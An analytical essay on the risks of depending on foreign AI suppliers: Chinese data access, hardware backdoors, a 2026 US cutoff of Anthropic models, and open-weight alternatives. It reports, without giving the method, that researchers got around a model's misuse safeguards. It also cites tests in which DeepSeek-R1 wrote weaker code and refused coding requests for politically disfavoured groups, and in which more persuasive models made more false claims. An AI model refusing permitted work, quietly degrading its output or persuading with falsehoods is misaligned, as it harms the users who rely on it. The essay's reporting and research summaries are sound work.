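China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The duty is broad and applies "in accordance with law", but the law does not specify what an agency may demand from a company or how the duty applies to foreigners' data abroad. The law is therefore not proof that every Chinese company spies for Beijing, although some Western politicians treat it that way. The Chinese government denies that it makes companies collect or store data illegally.

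Microsoft can fight an intelligence demand in court and publish at least a rough total of those it receives. A Chinese AI company has no comparable independent court to turn to, and none of the leading ones publishes such figures, so outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek has received thousands of demands or none. China's legal power is therefore at least as worrying as America's, though there is much less public evidence of its use.

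DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, stores its users' data in China. Data regulators in several countries soon investigated:

- Italy's regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data after the company claimed that European law did not apply to it.
- South Korea's regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent. The text of users' prompts went to an affiliate of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Yew and colleagues treat the investigation as an example of a state asserting control over what leaves its digital borders.
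- Berlin's data commissioner asked Apple and Google to consider removing the app, because DeepSeek had not shown that Germans' data was as well protected in China as in the EU.

These regulators found unlawful data transfers and poor safeguards, which matter in themselves and would make spying easier. None of them reported that DeepSeek had given data to Chinese intelligence. In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was sharing user information with China's surveillance apparatus, but published no evidence.

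A security failure gave firmer evidence of what DeepSeek holds. In January 2025, researchers at the company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with over a million log entries that included users' chats in plain text. Anyone who could enter the system could have read the chats, including a Chinese agency with an order or a foreign thief.

All of these cases concern DeepSeek's own app and servers, not the open-weight models that its customers download and run themselves.

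### Secret access through hardware

Hardware makers have given intelligence agencies secret access before. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments. In 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart secretly bought the company and had it sell machines with encryption weakened so that they could break it. American codebreakers read Iranian messages during the hostage crisis of 1979 and Argentine ones during the Falklands War. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. Journalists revealed the full story in 2020.

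Customers had bought from a neutral country partly to avoid this. Some grew suspicious, and in 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, who knew nothing about the arrangement. Yet many governments kept buying the machines. The Soviet Union and China never became customers, so the agencies could see much of the world but not their two main rivals.

The Crypto AG scheme worked so well because a cipher machine handles exactly the messages that spies want, and governments then broadcast those messages by radio, so the machine never had to send anything to the CIA. But an AI chip with a secret function for copying prompts would have to send the copies out through the data centre's network, where the operator could notice the traffic. A closer equivalent would be a chip that weakened the encryption protecting the data inside it, so that someone who already had access to the data centre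 could read it.

Spies can also alter hardware without the maker's help. A document leaked by Edward Snowden described how the NSA intercepted shipments of network equipment, installed surveillance devices and sent the packages on to customers.

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator claimed that American experts had called Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature, but it published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and argued that building them in would help hackers.

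Both sides' statements are less useful as evidence because China wanted its companies to buy Huawei's chips and Nvidia wanted to keep a market worth billions of dollars. Without a published examination of the chip, the allegation remains unproven.

Beijing had some grounds for suspicion, though, because some American politicians do want chips to transmit their location. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location, to catch smugglers. It had not become law by the end of that year, when Nvidia announced optional monitoring software for its customers.

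A location check can work by timing. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key that only it holds, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip's distance can be no more than

d = 200 × t / 2 kilometres,

where t is the time for the round trip in milliseconds. If a server in Singapore gets an answer in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres and cannot be in China. A slow answer proves much less, because the network may simply have been busy.

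Such a check shows the seller which country a chip is in. It does not reveal the doctor's notes, or even that a hospital is using the chip. But if the maker has to install the check through software updates, customers need some way to be sure that an update does nothing else.

### Bulk storage and machine analysis

The most detailed recent account of mass surveillance on a commercial cloud concerns the Israeli military. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and its partners reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They reported that the collection held 11,500 terabytes, or about 200 million hours of audio, most of it in the Netherlands. According to their sources, the unit used it to research targets for air strikes in Gaza. Microsoft investigated, found evidence supporting parts of the report and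 blocked the Israeli defence ministry from some cloud and AI services, as Windows Central's *Microsoft Azure data usage by ICE triples* also recounts.

A person listening for 2,000 hours a year would need 100,000 years to hear that much audio. At 150 spoken words a minute, the transcripts would come to 1.8 trillion words, or about 2.4 trillion tokens. At the illustrative price used earlier, one dollar per million tokens, a model could read them all for $2.4 million, plus the cost of transcription. NSA analysts could hear less than 1% of calls a decade earlier, but that share is no longer a natural limit.

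A model can read messages at low cost and still misjudge many of the people who wrote them. Suppose an agency scanned the messages of 10 million people for 1,000 foreign agents, using a model that classified 99% of people correctly. It would flag 990 of the agents along with nearly 100,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in a hundred would be right. In Gaza, being wrongly flagged could be fatal. Such mistakes matter less to a government that wants to know what another country's cabinet is planning, because it already knows whose messages to read.

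Israel was Microsoft's customer, and it could collect the calls because it controls much of the Palestinian telephone network. The case shows what a government can do once it has a population's communications in one place, but it is weak evidence that supplying a cloud gives the supplier access to them. Microsoft said that its review had not looked at the customer's content, and it acted only after journalists published their findings. Cloud companies may know little about what their customers store, at least when they haven't been ordered to look.

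### What encryption and local models hide

Encryption can make a legal order for data useless. If the Lisbon hospital encrypts its archive before uploading it and keeps the only key, Microsoft can hand over only scrambled files, but it also can't help if the hospital loses the key. Encryption still leaves metadata exposed, such as which account connected, when, and how much data it sent. An intelligence agency might learn something from a sudden burst of late-night activity at a finance ministry, even if every file stayed secret.

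Customer-held keys don't solve the problem for AI, because an ordinary model can't summarise encrypted notes. The hospital must let the service decrypt them, so they are readable on someone else's machine while the model processes them.

Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. The processor sets aside a protected area and encrypts its memory so the cloud operator's staff and software cannot read it. Before sending anything, the hospital has the chip produce a signed fingerprint of the program running there. If the fingerprint matches a version the hospital trusts, the hospital releases the key, and the notes become readable only inside the protected area. Chavez thinks the technique is getting close to protecting models in everyday use but is not yet a complete answer, especially for large-scale training.

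Confidential computing makes secret access much harder, but a determined supplier country could still gain it. The hospital has to trust that the program does not save or forward the notes after reading them, so someone independent needs to inspect it. The hospital also has to trust that the chip's signature is genuine, and the leading makers of these chips (Intel, AMD and Nvidia) are all American. In 2025 academic researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected areas on recent Intel and AMD processors. They needed physical access to the server, which rules out most criminals but not a cloud company acting under a government order.

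If the hospital runs an open-weight model on its own machines, neither the developer nor the cloud company handles its data. A file of weights is a list of numbers and can't send messages by itself, but the software around it can. An AI agent that searches the web for the doctor can also leak data, because its search terms may describe the patient. A hospital that wants full protection has to block those connections as well. It then becomes responsible for its own security, and hospitals are often bad at this. A small clinic may be more likely to have its data stolen by a criminal gang than by the NSA, and Microsoft's security staff could protect it better than the clinic can.

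A ministry drafting its position for trade talks with Washington should avoid American AI services, because the US government has a strong reason to want that draft and the legal means to ask an American company for it. Even a mediocre local model might be worth using instead.

### From selected accounts to whole countries

Section 702 is selective relative to the world's population, with 349,823 targets, or about one for every 23,000 people outside the United States. Some targets are organisations, and the agencies also collect what other people write to a target. If each target exchanged messages with 100 different foreigners, the programme would collect some messages from about 35 million people, less than half a percent of the population outside the United States.

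But a supplier country could learn what Portugal intends to do by watching a few hundred ministers, advisers and diplomats, not all 10 million Portuguese people. Watching 500 officials in each of 190 countries would take 95,000 targets, just over a quarter of the 2025 total. Nobody outside the government knows whether the targets are spread roughly this way, and many are probably suspected terrorists, hackers or drug traffickers. Still, these orders could clearly be used to monitor most of the world's governments, though not most of its people.

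It is less certain that governments collect AI conversations the way they collect email. American law already allows the government to demand users' conversations with a model, and the companies' reports show that they hand some over. There is no public evidence of any government collecting a whole country's prompts from an AI provider. Doing so would be technically much easier than recording the Bahamas' phone calls, because the prompts arrive as text on the servers of a few companies. The American legal process is built around individual targets, so bulk collection would require either a change in the law or spying without the companies' consent. A comparable legal barrier is much harder to identify in China.

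Better disclosure could settle part of this. The US government could let companies publish how many accounts FISA orders affect in each country, how many of those belong to governments or hospitals, and how many orders cover AI conversations. The European argument about monitoring would be much weaker if Microsoft reported that none of its 33,500 affected accounts belonged to a European public body, and largely confirmed if it reported that 5,000 did. The government resists publishing such figures because they would also help foreign spies, but it could let security-cleared European inspectors check them in private, as it accepted European overseers for its searches of SWIFT's banking records. China could start with much less, since even a rough total from DeepSeek would be new information.

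Company records can't reveal spying that the companies don't know about. To detect it, customers have to watch their own networks for unexplained traffic and let independent engineers examine the chips and the software that updates them. An examination that found nothing would be only partly reassuring. Most of Crypto AG's customers never found the flaw in its encryption machines, even though they had the machines in their own buildings for decades.

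## How much a supplier country can cut off or shape

Cutoffs leave much better public evidence than spying does, because a hospital notices within minutes when its AI service stops. It proves that the US government can cut the rest of the world off from a frontier model in one evening. The evidence on whether governments change their policies after losing a service is much weaker.

### The order of June 12, 2026

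On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. That model is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of vetted organisations that defend computer systems.

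Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that the company's researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of what followed. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A person familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat.

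In a letter Anthropic received on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company it needed a licence before supplying either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times.

The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. An online service usually has a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but none of these proves citizenship. If a quick check had wrongly passed 1% of 100 million foreign users, a million people would have had access in violation of the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality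 in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Anthropic's other models kept running. If the Lisbon hospital had been using Fable 5 for its discharge letters, it could have gone back to an older model the same evening and probably noticed little difference. A security team using Mythos 5 to find flaws before attackers did would have lost much more.

### Whether the order was lawful

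The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) by the American law firm Mayer Brown. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. Mayer Brown says using these grounds against every foreigner is unprecedented.

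It is also doubtful that using a model remotely counts as an export, since the weights never leave the server. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export if it involved no transfer of technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

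These doubts made no difference to foreign users in June, because Anthropic complied within hours and a lawsuit can take months. A supplier country can therefore impose a short cutoff with an order that its own courts might later reject.

### The reasons for the order

American officials feared that foreign hackers could use the models to break into computer systems. Sacks said the flaw made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the flaw narrow and argues that applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new frontier models.

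Anthropic later reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts made a similar argument in a letter to the government, according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) explains that Anthropic and the US government applied different tests. Anthropic asked whether its model gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere. A government can instead restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have it, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. Dependent countries have more to fear from this broader test, since nearly every new frontier model would fail it.

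European politicians quickly called the order a "kill switch" against Europe. Christakis disagrees in *The Anthropic episode*, arguing that the order singled out foreign nationals because of the law officials used, not to punish allies. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, including Americans. When that failed, they turned to export law, which applies to foreigners, because no other law could stop the service as quickly.

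That is the most plausible explanation for what happened on June 12. It fits the next stage less well, because Americans got Mythos 5 back before anyone else.

### The return of the models and the delay of GPT-5.6

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. It did not cover Fable 5 or give allied governments access.

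Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, nearly nineteen days after the shutdown. Anthropic and the government were still discussing when foreign partners could regain access to Mythos 5. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique over 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. It had also promised to cooperate on safety protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

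The government handled OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, more informally. Two White House offices asked the company to release it at first only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the government's first such request before a launch. OpenAI agreed, but objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the arrangement kept its best tools from "global partners who need them". After government testing, OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, thirteen days after the limited launch.

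A White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and a June 2 executive order bars mandatory licensing of new models. But OpenAI had just seen Commerce shut down a competitor's product, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. Informal requests also give foreign customers even less protection than the June 12 letter did, because they leave no formal order to challenge in court.

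### What allies asked for, and who gave way

The order came three days before a G7 summit in Evian, France. President Emmanuel Macron called the American reaction "strictly nationalist" and said France would put more money into its own AI industry in case cooperation failed, according to Newsday (2026). Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals in Britain had been testing the model when a foreign government switched it off.

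Allied delegates also discussed an exemption for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Being an ally might not have been enough to qualify. Semafor reported that American officials had worried about Mythos going to partners too closely linked to China, including a South Korean telecommunications company.

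Losing access to the models changed what allies said and where some of them planned to spend money. But Washington had not publicly asked allied governments for anything in return for restoring it, so we cannot tell from the episode whether they would have complied. Anthropic did give way. "They've done what we asked," Lutnick said in September (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026).

This still matters to dependent countries, because a government that can quickly make a developer change its model does not need those countries' consent. The new filter applied equally to programmers in Lisbon and Seattle.

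### The International Criminal Court's email

In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. American companies generally cannot do business with someone under such sanctions. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider.

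Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped serving the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. The company later told the British Parliament that the ICC itself had decided to disconnect Khan. According to Chavez, Microsoft corrected that testimony after reports that it had warned the court to cut him off or lose all service. Both versions could be partly true, since the court may have disconnected the account only because Microsoft had left it no good alternative.

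The pressure did not get the warrants withdrawn. On December 15, 2025, the court's appeals judges rejected an Israeli request to cancel them, according to the IBA, an international lawyers' association. Three days later the United States sanctioned two more judges, and the US secretary of state cited their votes, AFP (2025) reported. The United States had already sanctioned the prosecutor, his deputies and six other judges, some of whom also had trouble with their own banking and travel.

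We can't tell whether the court would have opened more cases without the sanctions. But it defied an explicit demand over the warrants, even though one official lost an account and the others risked losing theirs.

### Starlink and Ukraine

SpaceX needed no government order to restrict Ukraine's use of its Starlink service. In September 2022 Elon Musk, who controls the company, refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russian warships. He said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. His refusal prevented or delayed that operation, but Ukraine continued its campaign and attacked the Black Sea Fleet's base with naval drones the following month.

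A company with this kind of discretion adds to a dependent country's risk. Rules binding the American government, such as those Chavez proposes, would not have stopped Musk from refusing. Ukraine had no close substitute for Starlink, so it had to keep working with a supplier whose decisions it couldn't predict.

The US government has used Ukraine's dependence more successfully. In early March 2025 it suspended military aid and intelligence sharing, and the satellite company Maxar blocked Ukrainian users from a US government imagery service. About a week later, on March 11, Ukraine changed its position and accepted an American proposal for a thirty-day ceasefire, and the US ended the suspension.

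The case is strong evidence that cutting off critical support can win a concession, but much weaker evidence that cutting off a digital service alone can do so, because Ukraine was also losing weapons deliveries and had other reasons to repair its relationship with Washington. The concession was also limited, since Ukraine accepted a ceasefire that depended on Russia's agreement and kept its claim to occupied territory.

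A threatened cutoff can work even faster on a private company than on a government. A bank may have to close if it loses access to dollars, while a government can usually survive a month of disruption. According to Chavez, the US Treasury proposed in February 2026 to exclude the Swiss bank MBaer from the American financial system. The next day, MBaer dropped its appeal against losing its Swiss licence and went into liquidation.

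### Lost customers

Every cutoff gives customers a reason to leave. In 2025, the ICC decided to replace its Microsoft software with a European alternative. The University of Reading's *ICC's Microsoft break is significant break from US tech* (2025) treats the decision as a notable departure from American technology. Losing one court does Microsoft little harm, but losing many European governments would do much more.

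The company has therefore promised to challenge any order to suspend its European operations. It also keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if the company had to stop serving them. Chavez thinks such measures could slow a cutoff but not stop one.

Macron warned at the G7 summit that American AI companies could lose value if they switched access on and off like a light. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* predicts that poorer countries may turn to Chinese open-weight models if Washington restricts closed ones. The search for substitutes began within days of the June order.

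The risk of losing customers probably does more to discourage repeated cutoffs than to prevent the first one. Customers take months or years to switch suppliers, so most of the lost sales come after the supplier country has got what it wanted. Those losses also fall mostly on companies rather than on the officials who decide to cut off supply.

### Copies already downloaded

The June order did not affect copies of other developers' open-weight models that foreign customers were already running, but those copies would not fully replace a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, on a simulated 32-step attack. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished it six or seven times.

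The testers had turned off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have found those models less capable than the tests showed. Even so, a security team that lost access to the best American model would have been left with a clearly worse but still useful tool. The team would fall further behind if that tool's developer stopped publishing new versions.

### China's rare-earth controls

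China showed in 2025 how effective retaliation with rare earths can be, because manufacturers need them for magnets in cars, weapons and electronics.

On April 4, 2025, two days after President Trump announced broad tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and magnets made from them. Shortages forced Ford to close a factory in Chicago for a week in May. The United States responded by restricting exports of chip-design software to China. In the agreement that followed, China promised to approve more rare-earth exports and the United States lifted the software restrictions.

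The dispute resumed in the autumn. On September 29, the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Ten days later, China announced much broader rare-earth controls. After Trump and Xi met on October 30, both governments suspended their new measures for a year.

China therefore used the threat of a cutoff to get the United States to pause a security rule. In return, China suspended its own controls and agreed to buy American soybeans. Even with those concessions, this is better evidence than anything in the June order that the power to cut off supply can change a government's policy, including that of the country with the strongest position in AI.

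Few dependent countries could copy China. Portugal, for example, has no export that American companies need as urgently as Ford needed magnets. Fortune (2026) reported that members at the G7 summit were anxious about relying on American AI and on Chinese supply chains. A country that depends on both could face pressure from either side.

Counter-leverage also weakens with use, because the targeted country develops other sources of supply. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which operates an American rare-earth mine. If enough such projects succeed, China's threat to restrict rare-earth exports will have less influence on US policy.

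### Ways to shape a model

Shaping power affects people who keep their access to a model. Developers can exercise it in several ways:

- They can choose which texts a model learns from.
- They can reward some answers and discourage others in later training.
- They can add hidden instructions, called a system prompt, to every conversation.
- They can run a separate filter that blocks or replaces answers.

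The developer of a hosted model can shape its answers through training, instructions and filters, and can change the instructions and filters within minutes. When someone downloads an open-weight model, the file includes whatever the model learned in training, but whoever runs it controls the instructions and filters and can also retrain the model. In 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

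Chinese law requires some of this shaping. Rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services in China to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that could undermine the state. The rules do not apply to services unavailable to the public in China, but if a developer trains one model for use both in China and abroad, foreign customers may get the same restrictions.

### Tests of Chinese and American models

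Chinese models give more restricted answers about Chinese politics than American models do. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, compared Chinese and American models' responses to 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate replies when they did answer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI abroad, so it is valuable that independent academics agree.

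Political training can also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike published tests in which it asked DeepSeek-R1 to write code. About 19% of the programs had security weaknesses when the requests contained no politically sensitive terms. The share rose to 27% when CrowdStrike said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also refused nearly half of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, even after it had worked out how to do the task.

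CrowdStrike suggested that the weaker code could be an accidental side effect of training DeepSeek's model to follow the Communist Party's line, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had planned to sabotage anyone's software. A Tibetan organisation would be just as exposed whether or not the weakness was intended. The finding covers a model from January 2025, and newer Chinese models may behave differently.

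American models have slants too. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Maarten Buyl and colleagues had models from several regions describe thousands of political figures and then rate how favourable each description was. The ratings varied with the developer's location and the language of the question. Such differences can arise without government instruction, because developers in one country tend to share sources and assumptions. Even so, a country that uses only foreign models may import outsiders' views of its politicians.

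American developers can also change a model's politics abruptly. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Musk's xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Users noticed almost immediately because the answers were so strange. A small, consistent tilt in answers about trade policy would be far harder to notice without comparing thousands of replies.

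The American government has started to use its purchasing power to shape language models. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that met his administration's standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". The order does not apply to models sold abroad, but a developer that changed its main model to win federal contracts could easily supply the same version to a ministry in Lisbon.

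How much such influence could achieve is less clear. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Special training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the most persuasive models tended to make more false claims. But participants had agreed to discuss a political issue with a model that was trying to persuade them. A model that a doctor uses to write discharge letters has few chances to persuade anyone politically, and people can still get other opinions from newspapers and friends.

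Together, the tests support the claim that a model's origin affects its answers, but they offer much less evidence that a supplier country can change another country's politics unnoticed. Chinese restrictions are well documented because outsiders can find them easily. A government that wanted to influence foreigners secretly would avoid the topics that researchers usually test.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

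The American government has itself argued that a developer's influence over its models can be dangerous to customers. Early in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that restricts military contractors' use of Anthropic's products. Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for "all lawful purposes", because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

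On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a California court had found a parallel designation under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider the September decision.

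The ruling concerned what Anthropic could do, so it is not evidence that developers actually manipulate their customers. The California decision is also a reason to doubt the government's motives. But other governments can now use the Pentagon's argument. If an American company's influence over a model is a risk to the American military, it is at least as great a risk to the Portuguese military, which has no authority over the company. Portugal would also have to consider whether the company and the US government might act together.

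### What would show that cutoffs produce obedience

None of the best-known cases shows that a supplier country can use AI to control another government. Such a case would need a clear demand, a government that gave in to it, and good reason to believe that access to AI caused the government to give in.

| Case | Demand on those who lost access | Did they give way? | Was AI the main pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|
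| Anthropic's models, 2026 | None on foreign governments | Not tested | Yes |
| ICC, 2025 | Drop the case against Israeli leaders | No | No |
| Starlink near Crimea, 2022 | Do not use it for one attack | Only for that attack | No |
| American support for Ukraine, 2025 | Accept a ceasefire proposal | Yes | No |
| China's rare earths, 2025 | Ease trade and technology restrictions | Partly | No |

The closest thing to a direct test came in August 2025, when Trump threatened to impose tariffs on countries that taxed or regulated American technology companies, and to restrict their access to American chips, unless they removed the measures. Eleven days later the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for abusing its position in online advertising. Europe did not comply immediately, but Trump had not cut off any chips, so the case is weak evidence of how Europe would behave in a real shortage.

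Public cases may also understate the power of cutoffs, because a government may give in before one happens. A minister might drop a digital tax after a private warning, or without any warning, and say the decision was meant to help business. Cabinet papers and testimony from former officials could reveal such concessions, which would not appear in a count of outages.

Researchers could also compare how countries respond to the same demand, but they would have to account for existing ties, since countries that depend on American AI may be closer to Washington anyway. Suppose Washington asked twenty countries to abandon a digital tax, and eight of the ten that relied heavily on American AI agreed, compared with three of the other ten. If six of the first group and three of the second had agreed to a similar demand before the first group adopted American AI, the new dependence would account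 for only about two of the eight agreements.

Even that result would show only that AI helped win one concession. Proving lasting control would require evidence that the same governments gave way on important, unrelated issues over several years, against their stated preferences. The most convincing sign would be a government that obeyed while it had no other supplier and returned to its old policy once it found one.

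## Whether other countries can obtain real alternatives

A government with another supplier can refuse a demand more easily, but how hard it is to find one depends on the layer of the AI stack. Portugal could fairly soon store its hospital records on its own servers, but it could not afford to make the chips inside them.

The costs below are mostly rough estimates from Woodward and Rogoyski. They put a cluster of 100,000 AI chips at $3 billion to $5 billion, which works out at $30,000 to $50,000 per chip.

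| Layer | What a dependent country can get | Rough cost | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Imported chips, which keep working once installed | $30,000 to $50,000 each, including the cluster around them | Nothing, until it needs replacements |
| Data centres | Its own sites with local staff | Close to $40 billion for a one-gigawatt site, far less for government needs alone | Some of the backup sites and features of the largest clouds |
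| Models it runs | Open-weight models on national machines | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Several months of progress |
| Models it adapts | An open-weight model retrained for its own language | Under $10 million per model | Little, for local tasks |
| Models it trains | A frontier model, for very few countries | Hundreds of millions of dollars per model in 2026, and rising | Money for everything else in this table |
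| Data | Legal control and local storage | Modest, mainly for legal and regulatory work | Very little |
| Applications | Software from local firms | Ordinary software budgets | Little, though the model behind them may be foreign |

Running a large open model takes more chips than are needed to hold its parameters. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3. Its parameters would fit on 35, but the chips also need memory for the requests they are processing. At the prices above, 64 chips cost about $2 million to $3 million. A government with $100 million could buy 30 to 50 of these installations, enough for its ministries and some hospitals but not for a whole economy. It would also need people who can test and operate the models, and Woodward and Rogoyski expect this to cost tens of millions of dollars a year.

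### How far open models trail

Whether such a purchase gives Portugal a real alternative depends on how good the open models are. Researchers usually express their lag in months. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculates it as

gap = D − T,

where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, scored 51 on the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, so the gap was 3.4 months. But Anthropic's Fable 5 already scored 60. A customer who lost Fable 5 that month and switched to GLM-5.2 would have dropped nine points, a bigger loss than "3.4 months" suggests.

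The gap also depends on the skill being tested. The table combines findings from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* with a British government estimate reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

| Skill | Published | Lag of the best open models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
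| Cybersecurity | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The later rows of the table cover different skills from the earlier ones, so the table doesn't show that the gap doubled in a year. Open models seem to be further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability. All these figures leave out models that outsiders can't test, so the real gap is larger whenever a developer keeps its best model private.

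Kimi K3 is the best-documented case. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on 35 benchmarks published by its developer, Moonshot, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Developers choose which benchmarks to publish, so I would put more weight on government tests.

In July, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and GLM-5.2, the best open model a month earlier, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the leading models did so on an average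 of 20 of the 41 flaws.

A model several months old is probably good enough for the Lisbon hospital's discharge letters. A team defending the hospital's network would miss the frontier model more, although much of the team's work, such as sorting logs and deciding what to patch first, doesn't need one.

Attackers can download the same open models. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had created working attacks from Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users, for roughly $1,000 per attack. A country that refused to use Chinese models would still have to defend itself against attackers who used them.

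### The risks of Chinese open weights

In July 2026 no Western open model could match Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, according to Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shockwave* (2026). A country that wants the best open model therefore depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models.

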